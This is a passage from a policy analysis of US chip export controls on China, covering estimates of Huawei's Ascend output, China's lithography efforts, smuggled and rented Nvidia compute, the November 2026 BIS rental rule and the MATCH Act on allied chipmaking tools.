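| IFP | 62,000–160,000 B300-equivalents | United States, 6.89 million B300-equivalents | 1–2% |
| Epoch AI | 880,000 H100-equivalents (1.5 million chips) | Nvidia, 23 million H100-equivalents (5.9 million chips) | Under 4% |

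McGuire took the high end of published estimates as the median case and doubled it for the high case. In the high case, Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, while Nvidia's production grows by half each year. The total computing power of Huawei's chips still falls from about 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, because Nvidia's chips improve much faster. McGuire meant the 800,000 chips for 2025 as an aggressive assumption, but Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis both arrived at about the same number, so the high case deserves more weight than McGuire gave it.

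David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cited the IFP estimate to a Senate committee in June 2026 (Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*). A B300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 on 16-bit numbers, so IFP's range for Huawei is roughly 160,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents. The top of that range is less than half of Epoch AI's figure. Different assumptions about memory could explain the gap. Epoch AI's total would fall to about 500,000 without foreign memory stacks, and to 120,000 if the 950PR were also excluded.

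These estimates cover only Huawei. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes 80 percent of the AI computing power produced by Chinese companies, which would put the Chinese total at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent of Nvidia's. But according to IDC, Huawei accounted for only about half of Chinese companies' AI chip sales in 2025. If that is also its share of computing power, the total would be closer to 1.8 million, or 8 percent of Nvidia's.

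Peak speed also overstates how well Chinese chips perform. On paper, a 910C has about 76 percent of an H100's speed, but DeepSeek's researchers measured about 60 percent. Huawei does better in comparisons of memory bandwidth than of arithmetic speed. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output using Chinese high-bandwidth memory, measured by bandwidth, to rise from 1.4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 percent in 2028.

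Huawei's own target fits these estimates. The company aims to make about 750,000 Ascend 950PRs in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and Epoch AI uses the same number. Each 950PR is half as fast as an H100, so together they would provide less than 2 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's output for the year.

### Huawei's roadmap

In September 2025, Huawei planned to release the Ascend 960 in late 2027 and the 970 in late 2028 (China Economic Review's *Huawei unveils three-year AI chip roadmap*). A year later, it moved the 960 up three quarters to early 2027 and added an Ascend 980 for 2029 (City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*, 2026). The version due in early 2027 is the 960DT, which Huawei designed for training. A second version, the 960PR, is due in the third quarter of 2027, according to Inc. Russia.

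Each Ascend generation is supposed to be twice as fast as the one before, so an Ascend 960 would match an H100 about five years after the H100's release. The earlier date still narrows the gap expected in 2027. Epoch AI had compared Nvidia's Rubin with the Ascend 950 and expected Nvidia's best chip to be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's. Rubin would be only about nine times as fast as the 960.

Because SMIC is progressing slowly, most of the doubling has to come from putting more silicon into each package. Epoch AI points out that this takes either larger dies, which have lower yields, or more dies, and that a fault in assembly then wastes a more expensive package. As the chips on the roadmap get faster, the same number of wafers may therefore produce fewer of them.

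Huawei also links its chips into ever larger systems, which it calls SuperPoDs. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD connects up to 8,192 Ascend 950s, which together are equivalent to only about 4,100 H100s. Nvidia connects 72 chips in a rack, all of which can exchange data at full speed at the same time. Huawei cannot do that with thousands of chips, so it joins 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in a SuperPoD. Data travelling between distant chips shares links that can become congested, so the system works well only if software keeps most of the traffic between nearby chips.

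Huawei says it has already installed over 1,000 of its earlier systems. Each holds 384 Ascend 910C chips, so together they would contain at least 384,000. Inc. Russia reports that DeepSeek plans to put at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so a few large customers could quickly use up the supply.

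Huawei had planned to link 15,488 Ascend 960 chips in its next system, but the version it announced in September links 4,096. dpa-AFX's *Huawei Moves Up Ascend 960DT AI Chip Launch To Q1 2027* (2026) quotes the technology analyst Rui Ma, who thinks the change raises questions about Huawei's plans for expansion. SETN relays the view that Huawei lacks the capacity and the memory for the bigger version. A smaller system is also easier to build and keep running, so the change isn't proof of a shortage.

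### Stacking processors

Huawei's longer-term plan for working without EUV is to stack one layer of processor circuits on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It expects to match the performance of 1.4-nanometre chips by 2031, according to Caixin's *Huawei Targets 1.4-Nanometer Chip Performance by 2031 With New Design Architecture* (2026). Stacking would fit more transistors into each square millimetre of the chip's area without making them smaller, and would shorten the distance some signals travel.

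Huawei is starting with phone chips. It says its first partly stacked one, in 2026, has 54 percent more transistors per unit of area than the previous model. AI chips are harder to stack because they are larger and give off far more heat. If a factory bonds whole wafers together without sorting the dies first, a pair is usable only if both dies work. At the yields in the table above, about half the pairs of phone dies would be usable, but only about 12 percent of the pairs of Ascend 950 dies.

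US controls do little to prevent stacking, because they don't cover most of the machines for bonding dies or wafers. Besi, a leading maker of bonding machines, got 45 percent of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27 percent in the first half of that year. Chinese firms also have long experience packaging chips, and the memory maker YMTC already bonds wafers to make its products.

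Epoch AI expects the first stacked Ascend in 2030. Stacked AI chips may arrive earlier, because Huawei said in September that the 970 and 980 would use its "Tao" architecture, its name for a broader approach that includes stacking. Nvidia also plans to stack processors in its 2028 Feynman generation, using TSMC's 1.6-nanometre process. Stacking can considerably improve the performance of Huawei's chips, but it won't close the gap with Nvidia, whose stacked layers will be much denser.

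### SMIC's expansion and Chinese DUV machines

SMIC's expansion would go far beyond what Huawei needs today. Tom's Hardware reports that the goal is 100,000 wafers a month at 7 and 5 nanometres, and half a million by 2030. Huawei is also adding two factories, whose output could exceed that of SMIC's comparable lines. At the yield used earlier, half a million wafers a month would be enough for 150 million Ascend 950s a year, but the supply of memory would almost certainly limit production to far fewer.

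The factories also need lithography machines. If each wafer requires 50 exposures on a DUV machine, and a machine makes 200 exposures an hour for 20 hours a day, one machine can process 2,400 wafers a month. Half a million wafers a month would take about 210 machines. China already owns several hundred, as AEI reported, but many of them are making other kinds of chips. Reaching the 2030 goal would probably require more foreign machines and foreign engineers to service them, and the MATCH Act would make both harder to get.

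Chinese machines cannot yet replace them. In July 2026 a Shanghai company, Aishengna, delivered its first five DUV machines of the kind that uses water, and a factory began testing them on 28-nanometre chips, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes this as a step towards limited commercial use. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese production at five machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML. Even if they worked as fast as the machine in the example, each year's five machines would add capacity for only 12,000 wafers a month.

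Because the smallest feature a machine can print depends on its wavelength and aperture, a Chinese machine that matched ASML's on both could print 7-nanometre chips by repeated exposure, if it aligned the patterns precisely enough. China could therefore make AI chips without foreign lithography machines well before it has EUV, though not many at first.

### The Chinese EUV machine

Reuters reported on the prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen in December 2025. A team that included former ASML engineers had finished it early that year, and it filled nearly a whole factory floor. It could produce EUV light but had not made a working chip. Jacobs writes in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* that the government wanted working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

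The prototype surprised the industry. Earlier in 2025 ASML's chief executive had said China would need "many, many years" to develop such technology. But producing the light is only part of the problem. ASML's machines have more than 100,000 components, including mirrors from the German company Carl Zeiss that take months to make and align. The Chinese team took some parts from old ASML machines. A research institute in Changchun is developing mirrors, but they are still less accurate than Zeiss's. A usable machine must also run day after day without contaminating the wafers.

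By August 2026, China had still not announced a working chip made with its EUV prototype, according to James. In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a prototype light source and promised to bring it to market in three to five years. The company says Chinese suppliers made 90 percent of the components. The light source's reported performance is far below what a factory needs, and experts doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within the next decade, according to Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*.

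Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, is among the most sceptical. He says China announced a DUV machine a few years ago, but he has yet to hear of any factory using it for mass production. He also suspects that Beijing publicises prototypes to persuade Washington that the controls are pointless. That would be a reason to discount Beijing's announcements, but Beijing had kept the Shenzhen machine secret, and it became known through anonymous sources.

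If a Chinese EUV machine makes its first working chip in 2028 or 2030, China would still have to build about 20 reliable copies before EUV made much difference to its output of AI chips. Samsung recently ordered about that many EUV machines for one factory. So even the official timetable points to the 2030s.

### When China could make enough

When China could make enough AI chips depends on what "enough" means. China could meet its own companies' demand while Nvidia still made better chips, or it could match Nvidia's best chip but make far fewer than Nvidia does.

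Meeting demand at home is the easiest of these goals. ServerNews, citing IFP, reports that the compute available to Chinese companies will grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027. To supply all of that growth themselves, Chinese chipmakers would have to produce 4.2 million H100-equivalents in a year, two to four times their 2026 output. Actual demand is higher, because Chinese companies would buy more if they could.

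Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 if Chinese factories started 2 million memory wafers a month and used 30 percent of them for high-bandwidth memory. That wafer figure is optimistic, since even a high outside estimate puts China's memory capacity in 2030 at only 1.4 million wafers a month. If Chinese companies' demand for new compute doubles each year from 4.2 million H100-equivalents in 2027, it will reach about 34 million in 2030, roughly twice the top of Epoch's range. China would then meet its own demand in the early 2030s at the earliest.

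If Nvidia sold nothing in China, Chinese companies could have nearly the whole market for AI chips there and still leave most of their customers short. Bank forecasts of market share can therefore make China seem closer to making enough chips than it is. Bernstein projects that Huawei will have about 50 percent of the Chinese market and Nvidia about 8 percent, according to *The Great Decoupling* (Park, 2026). Morgan Stanley expects the Chinese market for AI computing to reach $96 billion by 2030.

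Matching Nvidia chip for chip will take longer. Huawei's Ascend 970, due in 2028, is likely to be the first Ascend to come close to Nvidia's B200, which appeared in late 2024. Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. Stacking might shorten that lag after 2030, but Huawei will be stacking coarser layers than Nvidia for as long as Nvidia can use EUV and Huawei cannot. If the experts who doubt that China can have a viable EUV machine within a decade are right, the lag will last until at least the mid-2030s.

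China is furthest from matching America's total compute. If Huawei can use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's yearly output to be about 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. If that ratio kept halving every two years, Huawei would not catch up until about 2041. Even in the optimistic case for 2030, which is much better for China, Huawei would make less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. The United States would also have the chips it had accumulated by then.

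The AI Futures Project's dates for when China could make chips without foreign suppliers are the early 2030s under weak enforcement and the late 2030s under strict enforcement. The earlier date is close to when China might meet its own demand. That does not mean China would catch up with the United States by then, because a country can make all its own chips and still make far fewer.

Events since 2025 support the early 2030s more than any earlier date for when China could make enough AI chips. China has begun to build its own DUV machines, and Huawei has raised production, but largely by using foreign memory that it may not be able to replace quickly. The timing now depends heavily on how fast CXMT can convert ordinary memory lines to high-bandwidth memory. In 2025 Patel and colleagues found that CXMT could still buy advanced machines from Japanese suppliers to make the vertical connections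 in the memory stacks. They argued that well-targeted restrictions on such equipment could greatly slow the conversion.

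## How much American computing power China gets despite the controls

Chinese chipmakers supply only part of the compute that Chinese companies use. Much of the rest comes from American-designed chips, which those companies buy legally, get from smugglers or rent in data centres abroad. The controls always prohibited smuggling, but until November 2026 Chinese companies could rent the best Nvidia chips with little interference.

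### Where China's compute comes from

No government or company publishes a figure for China's total compute. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that the chips Chinese companies had bought, smuggled, made or rented amounted to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. It gave a 90 percent chance that the true figure was between 1.8 million and 4.8 million.

Legal purchases are the best-documented part of China's American computing power, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their sales. ChinaTalk counts a little over 460,000 H100-equivalents bought this way. Nearly half of that comes from the 1.5 million H20s that Nvidia sold before April 2025. Each H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100, which understates its value for running finished models.

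IFP's report of October 2026 gave a much higher total of 4.6 million H100-equivalents, and news accounts differ slightly on how it breaks down, possibly because of rounding. ServerNews puts rented compute at 1 million H100-equivalents, or 22 percent of the total, while Mint puts it at 24 percent. Mint puts smuggled chips at 22 percent, and Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* puts them at a fifth.

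| Source of compute | ChinaTalk, April 2026 (H100e) | IFP, October 2026 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and home production | about 1.4 million | about 2.5 million |
| Smuggled chips | 450,000 | about 1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | about 1 million | 1–1.1 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 4.6 million |

The two columns use different methods, and ChinaTalk's count of smuggled chips stops at the end of 2025, so comparing them does not show how fast each source grew. ChinaTalk has also revised its figures. In November it estimated that rented chips supplied about a fifth of China's compute, and that rented clusters large enough to train leading models held 1.2 million H100-equivalents. These figures imply a total of at least 6 million, nearly a third more than IFP's.

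### Counting smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways, by counting the chips that disappeared from legitimate supply chains and by counting the chips on sale in China.

For the chips that disappeared, Epoch AI listed the cases in indictments and news investigations, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then allowed for false allegations and for smuggling that nobody had noticed. In simplified form,

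compute smuggled = compute in known cases × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

If half of the alleged compute reached China and a quarter of all smuggling is discovered, the estimate is about 560,000, close to Epoch AI's median of 530,000 for this method. The quarter is Epoch AI's guess, based partly on how often authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud. If only a tenth of smuggling were discovered, the estimate would be 1.4 million, and if four-fifths were, it would be about 180,000. Two cases, involving Super Micro and Megaspeed, make up nearly nine-tenths of the alleged compute, and no court has ruled on either.

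Epoch AI used sales in China to estimate the number of smuggled chips, multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. Journalists could find these sellers because Chinese law allows people to trade in chips that the United States restricts. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops. Sales per seller are much less certain, so Epoch AI used a range of 204 to 12,000 chips a year. It also assumed that about 18 percent of smuggled chips never pass through these sellers. The median estimate from this method was 700,000.

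Other estimates are lower but overlap with this one. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in 140,000 chips in 2024, and ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. Epoch AI's figure is higher partly because Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each worth about 2.5 H100s. The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, since ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale-market model from CNAS.

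Customs records provide a more independent check. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, because a smuggler has good reason to hide a shipment from Malaysian customs but little reason to hide it from Chinese customs. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or more than a quarter of Epoch AI's total. The gap is not proof of smuggling, since countries often record the same trade differently for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

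### A check from the demand side

ChinaTalk also estimated China's compute from the work that Chinese AI systems do. It concluded that running finished models takes about 237,000 H100-equivalents operating continuously. Companies that use AI through their own software account for about a fifth of that. Some 300 million casual users need about 1,000 H100-equivalents, because each sends only a few short questions a day.

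Chips in service don't work at full speed all the time. ChinaTalk assumed that they average 55 percent, which raises the requirement to 431,000. It added 128,000 for training, based on the chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model plus half as much again, because it suspected DeepSeek of understating them. It then assumed that only 20 percent of China's chips are in service at any moment, while the rest are in transit, in reserve or waiting for a data centre to open:

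(431,000 + 128,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

That matches the supply-side total almost exactly, and the two analysts did not compare numbers until both had finished. But the match adds little confidence in 2.8 million as a precise figure, because the result depends heavily on the 20 percent assumption. ChinaTalk considers anything from 10 to 30 percent plausible, which would give totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. With the central assumptions, the average Chinese chip for running models does only about 11 percent of the work it could. If that is right, China could get much more out of its existing chips by using them better, but if it is too low, China has fewer chips than ChinaTalk thinks.

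### Renting chips in other countries

In October 2023 BIS prohibited exports of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" based in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule did not expressly cover a data centre that kept the chips and sold a Chinese company time on them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the ten largest importers of advanced American AI chips.

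In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The drives held training data that could have taken months to send over the internet. The engineers' company had rented about 300 servers in Malaysia, or about 2,400 chips if each server held eight. They planned to train a model there and fly home with it.

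The business has since grown much larger. Data centres in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and on the Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026, and their tenants are probably Chinese, according to ChinaTalk. Three sites in Johor hold about 94 percent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI has linked to Chinese tenants. This concentration makes rented compute easier to control than smuggled chips, because inspectors would need to visit only a few very large buildings. Epoch AI's data may not include smaller arrangements or those in which the tenant hides behind another company.

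ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide a third of the compute that China can use to train its best models. This is more than their share of China's total compute, because the overseas clusters are much larger than those built with Chinese chips. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs that four Chinese labs had used Blackwell chips for six of their leading models. The US government has not approved Blackwell sales to China, so the labs would have had to rent the chips or obtain smuggled ones.

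A rented chip is also less of a loss to the United States than a smuggled one, because Washington can press a data centre in Johor to drop a Chinese customer but has no practical way to disable a chip in Shenzhen.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS's rule of 16 November requires a licence when a foreign data centre provides its Chinese customers with about 758 H100s or more. BIS adds together data centres that share computing work, so a supplier cannot avoid the limit by dividing the chips between sites. Renting through an intermediary does not avoid it either. National Law Review notes that the rule also covers chips already installed, so an operator needs a licence before it gives large Chinese customers the use of an existing data centre.

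Suppliers have to keep records of how each data centre checks its customers and their ultimate owners. If a data centre refuses to answer, the supplier must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. Operators that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or drop those customers. Otherwise they risk fines, criminal charges or being added to the Entity List, according to Mint. BIS will decide licence applications case by case and has not said what factors it will consider.

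The rule exempts chips used only for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show a user. The exemption does not cover systems that generate material. ChinaTalk regards the exemption as one of the rule's main weaknesses. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69 percent of its revenue from a company that appears to be ByteDance, which owns TikTok and also builds advanced AI models. The same chips can be used for recommender systems or for building AI models, and an inspector cannot tell which by looking at a rack.

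BIS could at least check whether a company's claim about how it uses its chips is plausible. ChinaTalk estimated that China's big recommender systems need about 30,000 H100-equivalents. That is a rough guess and may leave out TikTok's users abroad, but it is a small fraction of the compute in Johor. BIS would therefore have reason to doubt a company that claimed to use hundreds of thousands of chips there only to recommend videos.

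The rule also tightens the checks on foundries and packaging firms, addressing the kind of deception Huawei used to get chiplets from TSMC. These firms could previously clear a Chinese designer's chip by certifying that it met the rules. They now need a licence unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as "authorized". According to Holland & Knight, only designers based in Taiwan and certain allied countries can qualify, which excludes Israeli firms as well as Chinese ones. TSMC and Samsung have paused some shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi, according to a Financial Times report cited by ChinaTalk.

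BIS may have to defend the rule in court. It now holds that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, because those chips were "for an entity" in China, which contradicts the advice it had long given. WilmerHale notes that BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently on the premise that it needed new authority from Congress. A company punished for past rentals could cite both the earlier advice and BIS's support for the bill. Even if a court limited BIS's power over rentals, BIS could still refuse licences for new chips going to Malaysia and the other countries named in the rule.

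### How much delay the rule could cause

ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect by how many months it delays China's "frontier compute", which it defines as compute in clusters of more than 2,000 chips. If China reaches a level in June that it would otherwise have reached in March, the delay is three months. In ChinaTalk's model, every additional 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops adds a little more than a month of delay by the end of 2028.

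A simpler calculation gives similar results. If rented chips would supply a share *s* of China's frontier compute, the rule stops a fraction *f* of them, and China's compute grows by a factor *g* each year, then

delay in months = 12 × ln(1 ÷ (1 − *s* × *f*)) ÷ ln(*g*)

IFP's forecast of 8.8 million H100-equivalents for 2027 implies a growth factor of about 1.9. The share is a third today and was likely to rise without the rule, because IFP expected rented compute to nearly triple in 2027, to 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

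| Rented compute stopped | Delay if a third is rented | Delay if half is rented | ChinaTalk's rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 months | 0.9 months | a little over 1 month |
| 50% | 3.4 months | 5.3 months | a little over 5 months |
| 100% | 7.5 months | 12.8 months | a little over 10 months |

ChinaTalk's numbers are close to what the formula gives when half of China's compute is rented, so they are plausible if renting would have kept growing faster than China's other sources of compute. Under the formula, stricter enforcement also lengthens the delay disproportionately. If half of the compute is rented, stopping half of that renting causes a delay of 5.3 months, and stopping the rest adds 7.5 months.

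The share of rented compute the rule stops depends on how much it covers, how many licences BIS grants and how much escapes detection. Suppose the rule covers 95 percent of rented compute, BIS approves a fifth of that, and 30 percent of the rest escapes detection. The rule then stops 53 percent (0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7), which is worth five to six months. If a generous reading of the recommender exemption cut coverage to 50 percent, the rule would stop only 28 percent, worth about three months.

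A delay in China's compute does not delay its AI models by the same amount of time. If the rule halved China's frontier compute, it would double the American compute advantage. By the earlier calculation, each doubling adds only a little over three months to the gap between models when research methods spread freely. Chinese labs can also keep learning from American models, whether or not they can rent chips.

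The rule already seems to be affecting Chinese companies. Tencent's president has said that training of its Hunyuan models will slow, according to the Hindustan Times. The largest companies have stockpiles of Nvidia chips, but smaller labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have fewer reserves and need new models to attract investors. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cites a Bloomberg report of spare computing capacity in Asia, as one would expect if Chinese tenants were leaving.

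Chinese companies may look for compute elsewhere. A consultant quoted in the Hindustan Times thinks middlemen could lease it for them in countries such as Japan and Kazakhstan. The rule does not yet cover data centres inside the United States, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. Beijing could also release some of the H200s stockpiled in Hong Kong. People in the industry told Mint that some small operators with only Chinese customers might find it more profitable to smuggle their chips into China. If many did so, the rule would replace rentals, which Washington can stop, with smuggled chips it cannot recover.

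### Inspectors, prosecutions and location checks

In 2025 the United States had eight export-control officers abroad to check that chips were where their buyers said they were. One of them, based in Singapore, covered all of Southeast Asia. Congress has since provided more money, and the number of officers should reach 20 by the end of 2026, with new ones in Malaysia and Thailand. It could reach 65 by the end of 2027 if Congress approves the president's budget request.

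The Super Micro case shows both the value and the limits of such officers' work. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged the co-founder of Super Micro, a Californian server maker, and two others linked to the company over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology, including servers with Nvidia chips, to China, Reuters reports. The indictment specifically alleges that $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025, according to Epoch AI. Mint describes an indictment, apparently the same one, in which an officer who went to inspect the servers in December 2025 saw dummies. The visit helped the prosecution, but the real servers had been gone for months. The case has not been decided.

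Authorities have spent more than two years investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, diverted chips to China. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the other 50,000 or so went to China. Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. In late November 2026, BIS put the company and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries on the Entity List.

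Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia amid questions about Megaspeed but returned 11 days later, after President Trump intervened on his behalf. According to ChinaTalk, this makes it uncertain whether the Commerce Department will enforce the new rule. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, but Commerce has to apply it.

Enforcement can work when the government of a transit country takes part. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring permits to export chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent, according to 80,000 Hours. Some of that trade may have moved to other routes, so total smuggling probably fell by less.

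Software could check on chips more often than any officer. One method is to send a chip a message, have it return a reply that only that chip could have signed, and time the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, and the message has to go there and back, so

greatest possible distance in kilometres = 100 × reply time in thousandths of a second

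If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away and cannot be in China. A slow reply is less conclusive, because network congestion can also cause delays.

Nvidia has built software that can indicate which country a chip is in, but customers choose whether to use it. The Chip Security Act, one of the bills attached to the annual defence bill, would make location checks compulsory for advanced AI chips and require companies to report when chips are diverted. Reuters reports that Nvidia has opposed compulsory checks.

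Location checks would help against smuggling but not against unlicensed renting, because a chip in Johor would pass the check even while training a model for a company in Beijing. To catch that, BIS has to rely on the data centre's records of its customers.

### How much leakage the controls can bear

Smuggled and rented chips make up about 46 percent of China's compute by IFP's figures, nearly doubling what China would otherwise have. The United States still has about seven times as much compute as China. Without any smuggled or rented chips in China's total, it would have about thirteen times as much.

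The United States has about 32 million H100-equivalents of compute, seven times China's 4.6 million. For China to reach even half the American total, with its legal imports and home production unchanged, it would need about 13.5 million H100-equivalents of smuggled and rented compute, more than six times what it has now. Even before the new rule, IFP forecast that China's total compute would slightly less than double by 2027. If American compute doubles over the same period, the ratio will hardly change. The controls can therefore hold despite leakage on the present scale, as long as it grows no faster than American compute.

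The controls can tolerate much less leakage if the aim is to keep every Chinese developer away from the frontier. According to ChinaTalk, the rented clusters suitable for training hold about as much compute as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Several Chinese companies share these clusters, but if Beijing pooled them, one Chinese project could work at the scale a leading American lab had reached a year earlier. To secure the 12-to-24-month lead Anthropic hopes for, Washington would probably have to stop most of the rentals as well as most of the smuggling.

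Licences could add compute faster than smuggling does. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Southeast Asia. Those chips would provide about as much compute as China's entire rented supply. The US Bureau of Industry and Security returned the applications without acting on them. But it approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, though many never arrived.

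## How long the Netherlands, Japan and other toolmaking allies will go along

Chipmaking machines are much harder to smuggle than chips, and Chinese factories buy them openly. Five companies dominate the market: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. China spent $38 billion on imported chipmaking equipment in 2024, equal to 39 percent of the main suppliers' worldwide revenue, according to a House committee report cited in NTD's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Tougher Curbs on Chinese Chipmaking Tools*.

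No American company makes lithography machines for advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML bought the last large American maker, Silicon Valley Group, in 2001. ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, and ASML and Japan's Nikon are the only established makers of DUV immersion machines, which hold water between the lens and the wafer. If the Dutch or Japanese government let its companies sell freely, Washington could not make up for it by restricting American exporters.

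ASML also depends on American suppliers. A DUV machine needs a powerful laser as its light source, and ASML gets many of these lasers from Cymer, a Californian company it bought in 2013. American parts, software and chips let Washington claim legal authority over machines that ASML assembles in the Netherlands.

### From the EUV halt to national rules

In 2019 the Dutch government, under heavy American pressure, stopped ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute, according to *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), from the Dutch technology news site IO+. The US government could not forbid the sale itself because the machine contained too few American parts to fall under US rules at the time. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, from the conservative newsletter Amuse on X, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with Prime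 Minister Mark Rutte. American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment, and the Dutch let the export licence lapse.

The United States restricted its own toolmakers in October 2022, then asked its allies to follow. The American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an agreement in Washington on 27 January 2023 but never published it. Japan's new rules, which covered 23 kinds of equipment, took effect on 23 July. The Dutch rules, which covered ASML's more advanced DUV immersion machines, took effect on 1 September. Both governments wrote these as ordinary national licensing rules that did not name China.

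In October 2023 Washington claimed jurisdiction over two older ASML models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, when they were bound for advanced Chinese factories. The Dutch government extended its own rules to those models in September 2024 and took over the licensing. Washington was already licensing the machines by then, so some compulsion was involved, though Amuse on X presents the episode as proof that flexible pressure works. It suggests that the Dutch will accept a control they did not choose if they can administer it themselves.

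Chinese factories used the time to stock up. They accounted for about 15 percent of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40 percent in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. By one estimate they now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

### Repairing the machines already in China

US rules bar American companies from servicing equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips. ASML and Tokyo Electron are still allowed to do this work, even on machines their governments would no longer let them sell, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains. Toolmakers keep staff at the factories to calibrate machines, replace worn parts and prevent breakdowns. Servicing can bring in as much as a quarter of a toolmaker's income, so American companies complain that the rules lose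 them business while China still gets the service.

Some experts told ChinaTalk that the machines would stop working within a year if the allies also withdrew, while IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) expects yields to deteriorate within 12 to 18 months.

ChinaTalk doubts that the factories would stop. ASML and Tokyo Electron mostly hire local engineers and subcontractors for service work in China, who would stay there and could work for the factories directly. Parts would be harder to replace. The laser in a DUV machine wears out, and the established suppliers are Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton. RSLaser, a Beijing company, might provide a substitute, and unauthorised dealers already sell copies of other parts.

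Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography veteran quoted by the Hindustan Times, expects that if ASML stops servicing the machines, they will pass to Aishengna, the Shanghai company that delivered its first DUV immersion machines in July. Aishengna could hire ASML's former staff, take the machines apart and learn from their data. Ending service would therefore probably reduce Chinese output for a year or two and have much less effect after that, while helping a Chinese competitor. Washington may gain more from threatening to end service than from doing it.

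### The MATCH Act step by step

The MATCH Act would remove the differences between American and allied rules, by agreement if possible and by American law if not. The House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), introduced on 2 April, sets out the process:

1. **Listing:** The Commerce and State departments list the machines that no Chinese company makes in quantity at a comparable standard, and the Chinese factories that make advanced chips. The list of machines must include all DUV immersion machines, however precise they are.
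2. **Negotiation:** American officials ask allies to stop selling the listed machines anywhere in China, and to stop supplying or servicing the listed factories.
3. **Deadline:** After 150 days, the officials either certify to Congress that every ally has complied or name those that have not.
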